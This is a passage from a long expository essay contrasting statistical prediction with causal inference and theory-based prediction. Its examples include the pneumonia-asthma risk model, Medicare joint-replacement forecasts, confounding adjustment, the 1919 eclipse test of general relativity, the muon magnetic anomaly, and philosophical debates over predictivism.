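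Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the same 14,199 patients. It again gave asthma a negative contribution to risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. They propose letting experts edit the model, either by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This is a sensible safety measure, but the new number has to come from the experts because the data can't provide it. The intensive care explanation is also partly the doctors' conjecture. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, qualifies it with "probably" and adds that asthmatics may also notice trouble with their breathing sooner and seek help earlier.

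Researchers have also made this mistake after the 1990s. ECMO is a treatment in which a machine takes over the work of a patient's heart and lungs. According to van Geloven and colleagues, a review found 58 studies of models that predict how ECMO patients will fare. All 58 used data only from patients who had received the treatment, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

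### Umbrellas and rain dances

Many decisions need only an ordinary prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person in a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance with a person who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the second needs to know only how likely rain is, and can use anything associated with rain to predict it, including the number of neighbours carrying umbrellas.

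They express the difference with a derivative. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which the decision-maker knows. The effect of changing the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff, and its size depends on Y. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so this term calls for a prediction of Y. The second term includes ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it is a causal problem. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so the second term is zero. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so the first term is zero and the payoff depends only on whether the dance causes rain.

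Suppose a commuter would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $5 to avoid getting wet. She should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. She can make this decision from a fitted prediction of rain, without any theory of weather.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements for arthritis, which about 500,000 people a year received through Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery, so it is futile for somebody who will die soon afterwards. The researchers took 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 and fitted a LASSO to 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

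Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, which makes the operations look worthwhile. But among the 1% of held-out patients with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died. (The article's text once gives 56%, but only the 43.5% in its table fits its statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.) Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible people with a middling predicted risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived would have to wait.

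So the model is wrong about most of the people it would turn away, and whether the exchange is fair is an ethical question that the simulation does not settle. The case also relies on some causal knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues take the benefit of surgery from existing medical research and assume that the operation does not affect survival after the first month. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might gain the most, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. Another weakness is that the model learned from people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on, while the replacements had no operation, and surgeons may have had reasons that don't appear in insurance claims.

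These worries are much smaller than the one in the pneumonia case, where the decision changes the outcome. Sending an asthmatic patient home takes away the care that was keeping her alive. The project treated the choice between home and hospital as an umbrella problem, which assumes that the decision has no effect on the outcome, but that effect, ∂Y/∂X₀, was large.

Medical decisions often require both a prediction and an estimate of what a treatment will do, and the two can come from different sources. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a model with only two inputs, D-dimer and the site of the tumour, estimates which cancer patients are likely to get clots. Clinical trials can answer the separate question of whether an anti-clotting drug would help them. Identifying the patients most likely to die does not by itself show what would save them. Hernán and colleagues point out that a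 previous hospital stay may predict death from heart failure, but nobody proposes to reduce deaths by no longer admitting patients to hospital.

### Experiments

When the decision does affect the outcome, the most direct remedy is to randomise. In the exercise example, the lottery prevents mood and health from influencing how much people exercise, so P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)) are the same in the data it produces. If the researcher again fits a line by ordinary least squares, this time to the lottery data, she will get a slope of about 0.8 in the exercise world and about 0 in the others. To tell the mood world from the health world, she would need a second experiment that changes people's moods at random and records whether they exercise more.

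An experimenter who assigns a treatment at random doesn't have to know how it works or list everything else that affects the outcome. Hernán and colleagues call randomisation the best procedure for reducing the need for such knowledge. Websites use it constantly, showing each visitor one of two versions of a page at random. Without randomisation, researchers can get a treatment's effect wrong. Hernán and colleagues say that analyses that ignored basic causal considerations led a generation of doctors to believe that hormones after the menopause reduced heart disease.

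Van Geloven and colleagues think purely predictive methods can give the risk under each treatment only if the data come from randomised trials. They also think trials are poorly suited to this in practice, because they tend to be small and admit only certain patients. For many questions a trial would be unethical or take too long. Even a perfect trial usually gives an average effect, and it does not reach Pearl's top level, because nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from the same person on the same day.

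### Assumptions about confounders

An analyst who knows enough about the causes can sometimes calculate the effect from observational data. Van Geloven and colleagues examine a model, fitted to over 400,000 patients in New Zealand, that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it predicts a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The likely reason is that patients take the drug because of earlier high blood pressure, which is itself dangerous and was not in the model.

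A useful drug could look harmful, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 women have the same entries in the model, and half of them have had high blood pressure.

| Earlier high blood pressure | Women on the drug | Their risk | Women not on the drug | Their risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | 13% | 100 | 20% |
| No | 100 | 3% | 400 | 5% |
| All | 500 | 11% | 500 | 8% |

Within each row the drug lowers the risk. The totals point the other way because most of the women on the drug come from the high-risk group. To find the risk if everybody took the drug, the analyst weights the two groups by their share of all the women instead of their share of the drug's users. If Z is the confounder, the formula that Pearl gives is

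P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. With everyone on the drug, the risk is half of 13% plus half of 3%, which is 8%. With nobody on it, the risk is half of 20% plus half of 5%, or 12.5%. The ordinary conditional probability differs only in using P(Z = z | X = x) as the weights.

The formula is correct if Z is the only common cause of X and Y, but the data can't confirm that. In Pearl's example with these three variables, the causal assumptions have no testable consequences.

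Adjusting for every available variable can also give a wrong estimate of an intervention's effect. Arnold and colleagues consider whether chemotherapy causes clots. The analyst should adjust for tumour size, which affects both the choice of treatment and the risk of clots, but not for platelet count, because chemotherapy affects clotting partly by changing it. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can reverse the apparent effect. Among babies with a low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others, which Hernán and colleagues cite as the "birthweight paradox". A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is very small, the cause is often something more dangerous than smoking.

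A similar error nearly affected policy during the covid-19 pandemic. A British study of more than 17 million adults found a lower risk of death from covid among current smokers, in a model that also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. The paper warned against interpreting this result causally, but some policy-makers did so anyway. According to van Geloven and colleagues, this almost led France to exclude smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

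Fitted models are useful in this kind of calculation. With hundreds of confounders, most cells in a table like the one above are empty. The analyst can instead fit a flexible model that predicts Y from the treatment and the confounders, use it to predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, and average the differences. Pearl says that deep learning excels at estimating such quantities from sparse data. The model still needs checking, because a procedure tuned for accuracy may drop a weak confounder, as it might have dropped sunshine in the four-day kiosk example.

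Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, object to confining machine learning to this supporting role. They admire how a team at DeepMind, the AI company, built a model to predict kidney injury in hospital patients. The team kept adjusting the model until it predicted well and used medical theory only where it improved accuracy. Broadbent and Grote doubt that epidemiologists should forbid anyone to try the same approach for public health interventions, and argue that believing something is impossible is no reason to ban attempts at it. They also hope such work will turn up new ways of classifying diseases and risks.

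That is a fair argument against a ban, but it leaves open where the missing information would come from. Broadbent and Grote themselves grant that causal knowledge is very plausibly needed, and that they had no example from public health. Checking would also be difficult. Hernán and colleagues run a competition in which their students build predictive models and the lowest held-out error wins. They found they could not hold one for causal estimates, because teams with different knowledge of medicine can reach different answers, and often nothing in the data shows which is closest to the truth.

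### Learning from one's own actions

A system can also learn the effects of its actions by acting and recording what happens. Suppose the kiosk owner has two signs and wants to know which sells more ice cream. On most days she puts up the sign with the better average so far, and on one day in ten she tosses a coin to choose. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. She learns only what the chosen sign earned that day, which Seldin's textbook calls "bandit feedback". *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places bandits at Pearl's level of "doing" and ordinary fitting to data at the level of "seeing".

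How she chooses the sign matters. If she always put up the red sign on sunny days, the weather would be a confounder again, and red would look better than it is. If a computer program chooses instead, using only inputs it has stored and a random number, the analyst knows everything that influenced the choice and can adjust for it. Nobody has such a complete record of why doctors sent particular patients to intensive care.

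*Reinforcement learning* extends the idea to sequences of actions, in which a reward may come many steps later. A program that plays the board game Go against itself can try a move, record who wins and repeat this millions of times. Hernán and colleagues accept that the distinction between prediction and causal inference becomes unnecessary in this setting, because the program has the rules and the full state of the board and can run any number of experiments. Training a chatbot on people's ratings similarly teaches the network how its answers affect the ratings, but doesn't directly teach it what would happen to a patient who followed its advice.

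Hernán and colleagues give epoetin, a drug for kidney patients, as a contrasting example. To work out which doses keep patients alive, a program would need to know how the dose interacts with everything from cells to social conditions, and it can't try out doses on millions of patients. The same obstacle would apply to pneumonia, because a system that learned purely by trial and error whether asthmatics with pneumonia are safe at home would have to send some of them home and count the deaths.

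## How a physical theory yields a prediction, and what makes it novel

In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated how far the sun would bend a ray of starlight, an effect nobody had ever measured. He had no past cases to fit, so he deduced the angle from a theory and a description of the situation.

### From a law to an angle

The *laws* come from Einstein's general theory of relativity. Matter curves space and time, a set of equations gives the amount of curvature, and light follows the straightest path available. The *starting conditions* describe the particular case, a round sun of mass M and a ray from a distant star that grazes the sun's edge at a distance R from its centre. The physicist also needs *auxiliary assumptions* about everything else that could shift the star's image, such as gas around the sun, the earth's atmosphere or the telescope's mirror.

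The deduction is easier to follow in the older, Newtonian picture, in which space is flat and gravity pulls on light as it pulls on a stone. Suppose a particle moving at the speed of light, c, passes the sun in a nearly straight line. When it is x metres from its closest point, the sideways pull gives it an acceleration of GMR/(R² + x²)^(3/2), where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity. It crosses each short stretch dx in a time dx/c, so over the whole path it picks up a sideways speed of

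(GMR/c) ∫ dx/(R² + x²)^(3/2) = 2GM/(cR)

Dividing this by the forward speed c gives the angle, 2GM/(c²R). The German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner published a similar value in 1804, and Einstein reached it by another route in 1911. According to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, Einstein later realised that there was a second contribution, because the sun's mass also curves the space the ray crosses. This contribution is as large as the first, so the full deflection is

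4GM/(c²R)

For the sun, GM is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s² and R is 6.96 × 10⁸ m. With c equal to 2.998 × 10⁸ m/s, the formula gives 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). A two-centimetre coin looks about that wide from 2.4 kilometres away. The Newtonian calculation gives half as much, which astronomers of the time wrote as 0.87 arcseconds.

This calculation used no eclipse data. Physicists had measured c on earth, and astronomers had worked out GM from the length of the year and the earth's distance from the sun. *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) notes that Einstein repeatedly stressed that his theory had no free parameters. If astronomers had measured 1.2 arcseconds, he would have had no number to adjust. The kiosk owner, by contrast, estimated her ten cones per degree from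 cone sales.

### The eclipse of 1919

Stars that appear close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse. The eclipse of 29 May 1919 was exceptionally suitable because it was long and the sun stood in front of a bright star cluster, the Hyades. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, supported two British expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, and Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to the island of Principe, off West Africa. They photographed the stars around the darkened sun and compared the plates with night-time photographs of the same stars. The shifts on the plates were only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

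Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, set out to determine whether the deflection was zero, 0.87 or 1.75 arcseconds. The table gives their results, with uncertainties that Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody converted to standard deviations. An astrograph is a telescope for photographing wide areas of sky.

| Telescope | Plates used | Stars | Deflection at the sun's edge (arcseconds) | Distance from 1.75 | Distance from 0.87 |
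|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 standard deviations | 6.2 standard deviations |
| Principe, astrograph | 2 | 5 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 standard deviations | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Sobral, astrograph | 16 | 7 to 12 | 0.93 or 1.52 | no stated uncertainty | no stated uncertainty |

The 4-inch telescope supplied most of the evidence. Cloud spoiled most of the Principe plates, and the remaining two could not firmly exclude the Newtonian value. The Sobral astrograph lost focus during the eclipse and recovered by evening without adjustment, and its result depends on whether its magnification had also changed. A change in magnification pushes star images outwards, as gravity does, but it moves the stars farthest from the Sun most, while gravity moves the nearest ones most. Astronomers can separate the two effects when the images are sharp, but these were blurred,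 and they gave a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds if the magnification had changed and 1.52 if it had not. Dyson and colleagues reported 0.93 in their conclusions but gave it little weight.

In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias. They argued that the discarded plates were about as good as the ones from Principe, and that the expeditions confirmed Einstein only because the astronomers threw out part of the data. The accusation spread through popular books.

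Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody repeated both analyses and found a statistical error in Earman and Glymour's. Earman and Glymour had judged the Sobral astrograph by the scatter among its plates, 0.48 arcseconds, and compared this with the total uncertainty at Principe, 0.45. The comparable figure for the scatter at Principe was 0.22. Scatter also leaves out any error that shifts every plate the same way, as a warped mirror can. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody then combined all three data sets in several ways using standard statistical weights, and each gave a deflection slightly but not significantly above Einstein's value.

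The charge against Eddington is also probably misdirected. In *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), Daniel Kennefick concludes from letters and data sheets that Dyson rejected the plates and that Eddington probably had no part in the decision. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) reports that Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity. The data sheets from Dyson's team show that the plates supported the Newtonian value only if the magnification had changed a great deal.

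Eddington had to explain why two cloudy plates from Principe should be trusted over sixteen clear ones from Sobral, and he admitted that at first sight everything favoured Sobral. He argued that he had determined the magnification at Principe separately, using photographs of another part of the sky. The difference he had to detect between the two theories was therefore 0.6 arcseconds, compared with 0.3 when the magnification is unknown. The argument is good, although he was defending his own data.

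### When the measurement disagrees

A failed prediction shows only that at least one premise is wrong, and the wrong one may be an auxiliary assumption. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, call these background assumptions the "framework" of a theory, and they include assumptions about how the equipment works. Dyson and colleagues checked one such assumption, that gas around the sun had not bent the light by refraction. To cause the observed deflection, the gas at a height of one solar radius would have needed to be as dense as air at about 1/140 of normal pressure, which they thought was out of the question.

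Other measurements also disagreed with general relativity. The theory implies that light from the sun should be slightly redder than light from the same atoms on earth, but the best measurements in 1919 did not show this. Dyson and colleagues wrote that if the disagreement was final, the theory would need considerable changes. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich later photographed an eclipse from Sumatra and measured a deflection of starlight 30% above Einstein's value, as *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026) recounts. His team announced that this was incompatible with the theory.

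In each case the measurements turned out to be at fault. Astronomers confirmed the reddening unambiguously in the 1960s, and the textbook *Relativity* (2023) reports that modern experiments agree with the predicted bending far more precisely than any early eclipse measurement did. Still, someone who always blames the instrument can protect any theory. Blaming the Sobral astrograph was reasonable because its images were visibly blurred, which was a reason to distrust them regardless of the deflection they gave. *Gravitational Light Deflection* (2026) calls the 1919 result important evidence but not a "clinical" validation of the whole theory, which seems about right.

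### Predictions about arrangements nobody has tried

The formula also applies to bodies other than the sun. Dyson and colleagues noted that Jupiter would bend light by at most 0.017 arcseconds, far too little for them to measure. Replacing the sun with a body of the same size and twice the mass would make the deflection at the edge 3.5 arcseconds. This is a prediction of an effect, reached by deduction. In the notation of the last section, the intervention is do(M = twice the sun's mass).

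A model fitted to data could not have produced this prediction, because in 1915 there were no measured deflections to fit. Even a million measurements from stars near the sun could not show how the bending depends on mass, because M would have the same value in every row. The physicist gets that dependence from the law, which other evidence supports. She can still be wrong, since the Newtonian formula also gives a deflection for a heavier sun, but only half the correct value.

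The 1919 eclipse was close to an experiment, although the astronomers couldn't move the sun. The stars' positions have no influence on when an eclipse happens, so the astronomers could compare the same stars with and without the sun in front of them. But the sun's heat, as well as its gravity, could affect the comparison, because heat can distort a mirror. At Principe, cloud shielded the telescope, and Eddington took all his plates within one degree of the same temperature.

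In *On the Notion of Cause* (1913), Bertrand Russell objected to describing physics in terms of causes, arguing that the advanced sciences did not need the word "cause". When bodies attract one another, he wrote, there is no cause and no effect, only a formula. The equations usually work in both directions in time, so the present state of the planets fixes their past positions as firmly as their future ones, and nothing in the equations makes one state the cause of another.

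Russell was right about the equations. The light-bending formula can be rearranged to give M = αc²R/(4G), where α is the angle, and astronomers use relations of this kind to weigh galaxies by how much they bend the light behind them. But nobody could make a galaxy heavier by bending the light some other way, for instance with a lens. A physicist can't learn this from the formula alone, and also needs a description of the arrangement to know which quantities somebody could set from outside and which would then follow. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied to Russell in 1979 that without causal laws we could not tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Russell's objection limits what we can read off a fundamental equation, but a physicist who uses the equation to say what a heavier sun would do is still making a causal claim.

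### Physicists also measure their constants

Physics could also be called a kind of fitting, because physicists have to measure G and the mass of the sun. The magnetism of the muon, a heavier and short-lived relative of the electron, is a good test of this argument, because the prediction for it is among the most precise in physics and changed substantially in 2025.

A muon acts like a tiny magnet, and physicists describe its strength by a number g. The simplest theory gives exactly 2. Interactions with short-lived particles around the muon raise this slightly, and physicists predict the *anomaly*, (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.001166. The prediction comes from the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity. The table lists the contributions in units of 10⁻¹¹, taken from *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama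 and colleagues, 2025). The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic force | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak nuclear force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong force, vacuum polarisation | 7,045 | 61 |
| Strong force, light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Predicted total | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured value | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

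Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the third row, which makes up only 0.006% of the total. *Vacuum polarisation* means that a photon near the muon briefly turns into other particles, here ones made of quarks. The strong force that binds quarks is too strong for the usual method of adding ever smaller corrections. Until recently, physicists got the main part of this contribution from measurements of a different process, the production of such particles when electrons collide with their antiparticles, positrons. The formula is

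(αm/3π)² ∫ K(s) R(s)/s² ds

where m is the muon's mass, α now stands for the strength of the electromagnetic force, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the measured rate of production, and K(s) is a function known from theory.

In 2020 this method gave 6,931 ± 40. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) reports a 2025 value of 7,132 ± 61, an increase of 201. With the older input, the gap between the measured and predicted anomaly would be about 239 units, more than five times the combined uncertainty. Many physicists had hoped such a gap would reveal unknown particles. With the new input, the gap is 38 ± 63, so there is no sign of a discrepancy.

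The input changed because the collision experiments disagreed. CMD-3, an experiment at a Russian collider, measured the most important process using 34 million events and got a higher rate than earlier experiments. Experts questioned the team at a series of seminars and found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues judged the data sets too inconsistent to average and saw no scientific grounds for dropping any of them. They switched to *lattice* calculations, in which supercomputers solve the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time.

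The collision data are still in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that the new calculations seem to have ended a 25-year-old puzzle but clash with other experimental results. In *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (November 2026), Lees, Poireau and colleagues present a new analysis from the BaBar experiment. They put the largest part of the input at 5,259 units, or 5,178 when combined with their 2009 result. The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) describes plans for an independent check at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which would scatter muons off electrons.

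Physicists do rely on measured inputs, and their stated uncertainties can be too small. The prediction changed in 2025 by five times the uncertainty given in 2020. But nobody chose any of these inputs to make the predicted magnetism come out right. The collision rates come from colliders, and the lattice calculations take their few constants, such as the masses of the quarks, from the measured masses of other particles. A fitted model learns from past values of the quantity it predicts, whereas a physicist uses a law to predict one phenomenon from measurements of another, as Einstein used the value of GM from the earth's orbit to predict the bending of starlight. The method based on collisions comes closest to fitting, because R(s) is a curve drawn through data, but it still uses a law to calculate the magnetism from the collision rates.

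The disagreement among the collision experiments was a good reason to switch. But by 2025 everybody knew the measured value, and the switch brought the prediction into line with it, which shows why people care whether a theorist knew the answer in advance.

### What counts as novel

Philosophers call fitting a theory to evidence already in hand *accommodation*. *Predictivism* is the view that successful predictions support a theory more than accommodated evidence does. Whether this view is plausible depends on what makes a prediction new, and general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit shows how much definitions of novelty differ.

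Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the sun, the *perihelion*, moves slowly around the sun. Newton's theory accounts for most of this movement by the pull of the other planets. The remainder is the drift that astronomers already knew about, which they put at 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century. General relativity gives an extra movement in each orbit of

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury, a is 5.79 × 10¹⁰ m and e is 0.206, which gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. The formula uses the same GM and c as the one for starlight.

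Evidence has *temporal novelty* if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. The bending of starlight was temporally novel evidence for general relativity, but the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes the obvious problem that the strength of the evidence then depends on when somebody happened to look.

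*Use-novelty* requires only that the theorist did not use the evidence to build the theory. The philosopher Elie Zahar proposed a version of this in 1973, with Mercury as his example, because he thought Einstein had not used the planet's orbit to construct his equations. Earman and Glymour disputed his account. Einstein and Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's orbit from an earlier draft of the theory in 1913 and got too small a figure, and Einstein later listed this among his reasons for giving up the draft. So he used Mercury's orbit to help reject a wrong theory, even if he didn't take any number in the right one from it. Critics also object to making the strength of evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking.

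In 1974 the philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if the theory's best rival does not imply it. Both Mercury's remainder and the 1.75 arcseconds are novel in this sense, since Newton's theory did not straightforwardly imply either. The date of discovery and the theorist's thoughts do not matter on this definition, but a fact could stop being novel if somebody invented a better rival.

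### The case for extra weight

Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then announces that the theory predicts that evidence. Most people would say she has cheated. If it makes no difference whether a theory predicted the evidence or was adjusted to fit it, it's hard to see what she gained by lying.

A false assumption can contribute to a correct prediction of a surprising result. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846, even though both men had assumed that the planet was much further from the sun than it is. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell therefore went too far when he claimed that a theory cannot make such a prediction by chance, and so must be true.

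Karl Popper was more interested in whether a prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. As a young man he noticed that the followers of Marx and Freud could explain anything that happened, whereas Einstein's theory could have failed its test in 1919. He argued that a successful prediction should count as confirmation only if it was risky. He thought scientists could tentatively accept a theory that had survived such tests, but not that its success made it probable. Imre Lakatos extended the idea to whole research programmes, in which scientists keep a core of claims and adjust other assumptions to protect it. In his view, a programme makes progress if each adjustment also predicts some new fact. The phlogiston theory shows an adjustment that failed to do this. Some chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston,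 and when they learned that some materials gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This explained the gain but predicted nothing else that anyone could check.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, makes the case with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. We would give that last claim a probability of about a half. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 are right. We would then be nearly sure about the hundredth, even though both people made the same claim about all 100 tosses and the same 99 results agree with it.

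Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that a person has a reliable method for predicting coin tosses. Someone guessing would call 99 tosses correctly with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so after 99 correct calls the odds that the person has a reliable method are about 630,000 to 1. Reciting known results is easy with or without such a method, so it doesn't change the onlooker's opinion. In Maher's view, prediction is therefore evidence about the method that produced the theory.

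He thinks the same happened with the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev listed 62 elements and described three more that he said chemists would find. After chemists found two of them, scientists became much more confident about the third, although the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before chemists found the third element, germanium, in 1886. Historians disagree about how far the predictions persuaded chemists. Douglas and Magnus think this is still unclear, because the table also organised the known elements very well.

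The philosopher Marc Lange varied the coin story by supposing that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and that both people say the hundredth will continue the pattern. We then trust them about equally, because anybody can see the pattern. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the parts of a hypothesis belong together, so that success with some of them is evidence for the rest.

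John Worrall's account fits a good deal of real physics. A theory usually has a general core and some *free parameters*, numbers that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist shines the lamp through two slits half a millimetre apart and sees bright bands 2.36 millimetres apart on a screen two metres away. The theory gives the spacing as wavelength × distance ÷ slit separation, so the wavelength is 590 nanometres. The bands support this value if we already accept that light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have led her to a different wavelength. She then replaces the two slits with a single one a tenth of a millimetre wide. With the wavelength fixed, the theory predicts that the first dark band will be 11.8 millimetres from the centre. If it appears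 there, it supports the wave theory.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that the order of theory and evidence never matters in itself, and that Maher's view, properly stated, is a less exact version of his own. On his account, it makes no difference that astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it, because Einstein's theory had no parameter that he could adjust to fit it. Similarly, Copernicus explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky by putting the earth in motion, since a faster planet overtakes a slower one. Ptolemy had to add a small circle to each planet's path and adjust its size until it matched the observations.

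Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connect the dispute to overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on part of the data and predicted the rest accurately, while Annie saw everything first. Annie may have followed the noise too closely, and Penny's success is evidence that she did not. Holding back test data gives similar protection to a fitted model. But if we can inspect both theories, we can check for overfitting directly. One method, from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, scores a family of curves by

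log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best straight line has two parameters and a log-likelihood of −42, while a wavy curve has six parameters and a log-likelihood of −40. Subtracting the number of parameters from the log-likelihood gives the line a score of −44 and the curve −46, so the line should predict better. Hitchcock and Sober see no further value in knowing who predicted what once we know both scores. Douglas and Magnus reply that the formula needs assumptions and applies to patterns in data, while theories are harder to score. Scientists never have complete information about how a theory was developed, so they need successful predictions as a check.

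### The case against

John Stuart Mill, arguing with Whewell, thought that fulfilled predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." He argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, such as an older theory or a physical argument, which a theory made up to fit the data lacks. The extra support comes from those reasons, so a lucky guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

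The philosopher Colin Howson showed that the most extreme form of predictivism, on which a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit, is wrong. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets thousands of times, replacing it each time, and finds that 30% of the draws are black. She proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. She built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo gives a similar example, in which a teacher calculates her pupils' average test score from their individual scores. The method would have fitted any scores, but it would hardly have produced a false average. In Mayo's view, the question is whether the test would probably have exposed the hypothesis if it were false.

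Mayo applies this to the eclipse. The astronomers inferred from the odd Sobral plates that the sun's heat had distorted the mirror, and set the plates aside for that reason. This was accommodation, but she thinks it was legitimate because they had good evidence of the fault. Robert Hudson, another philosopher, gives historical reasons to doubt their explanation of the fault. The dispute matters less because Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody calculated that including the plates would barely change the result.

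Another difficulty is that two people can arrive at the same theory, one by studying a measurement and the other without knowing of it. If support depends on what the theorist knew, the same measurement supports the same theory both strongly and weakly. *Introduction* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014) summarises an argument of this kind by Votsis, who wants to exclude such accidents of history from the theory of evidence.

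Many philosophers have settled on *weak predictivism*, the view that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a theory without adjustable parts. This seems the most sensible position. Anybody can check that Einstein's formulas for Mercury and for starlight have nothing to adjust, so it matters little which measurement came first. But the analysts who matched tweets to past elections made many small choices that others cannot see. In such cases, a forecast made in advance is much better evidence than a match found afterwards.

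Accommodated evidence can even have an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument that researchers are less likely to have manipulated data that existed before the theory. The astronomers who tracked Mercury in the nineteenth century could not have been trying to help Einstein, but critics accused Eddington of doing so.

Brush, the historian who studied how physicists use the word "predict", found in a 1989 study that they gave light bending no extra weight for having been predicted in advance. Popper's argument suggests that they should have, and the eclipse result did make Einstein famous. If anything, physicists regarded Mercury as stronger evidence. Other theorists had spent decades trying and failing to explain its orbit, for instance with an undiscovered planet close to the sun, whereas in 1919 nobody had yet had time to look for another explanation of the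 bending. Dyson and colleagues cited Mercury's 43 arcseconds alongside their own result as confirmation of Einstein's theory, and did not discount it for being already known. Brush did conclude that successful forecasts helped to win acceptance for Mendeleev's table, though Worrall and the chemist Eric Scerri dispute this.

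## Whether accurate predictors learn physical laws

A network fitted to old planetary positions and a physicist using Newton's law of gravity may predict the same position for Mars next month. This agreement doesn't show whether the network has learned the law, since a curve fitted to the old positions could give the same answer. Astronomers had both fitted curves and Newton's law in the seventeenth century, which makes the planets a good test case.

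### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law

Johannes Kepler found that every planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If r is the planet's distance from the sun, and x and y are its coordinates measured from the sun, the ellipse is

r = L − px − qy

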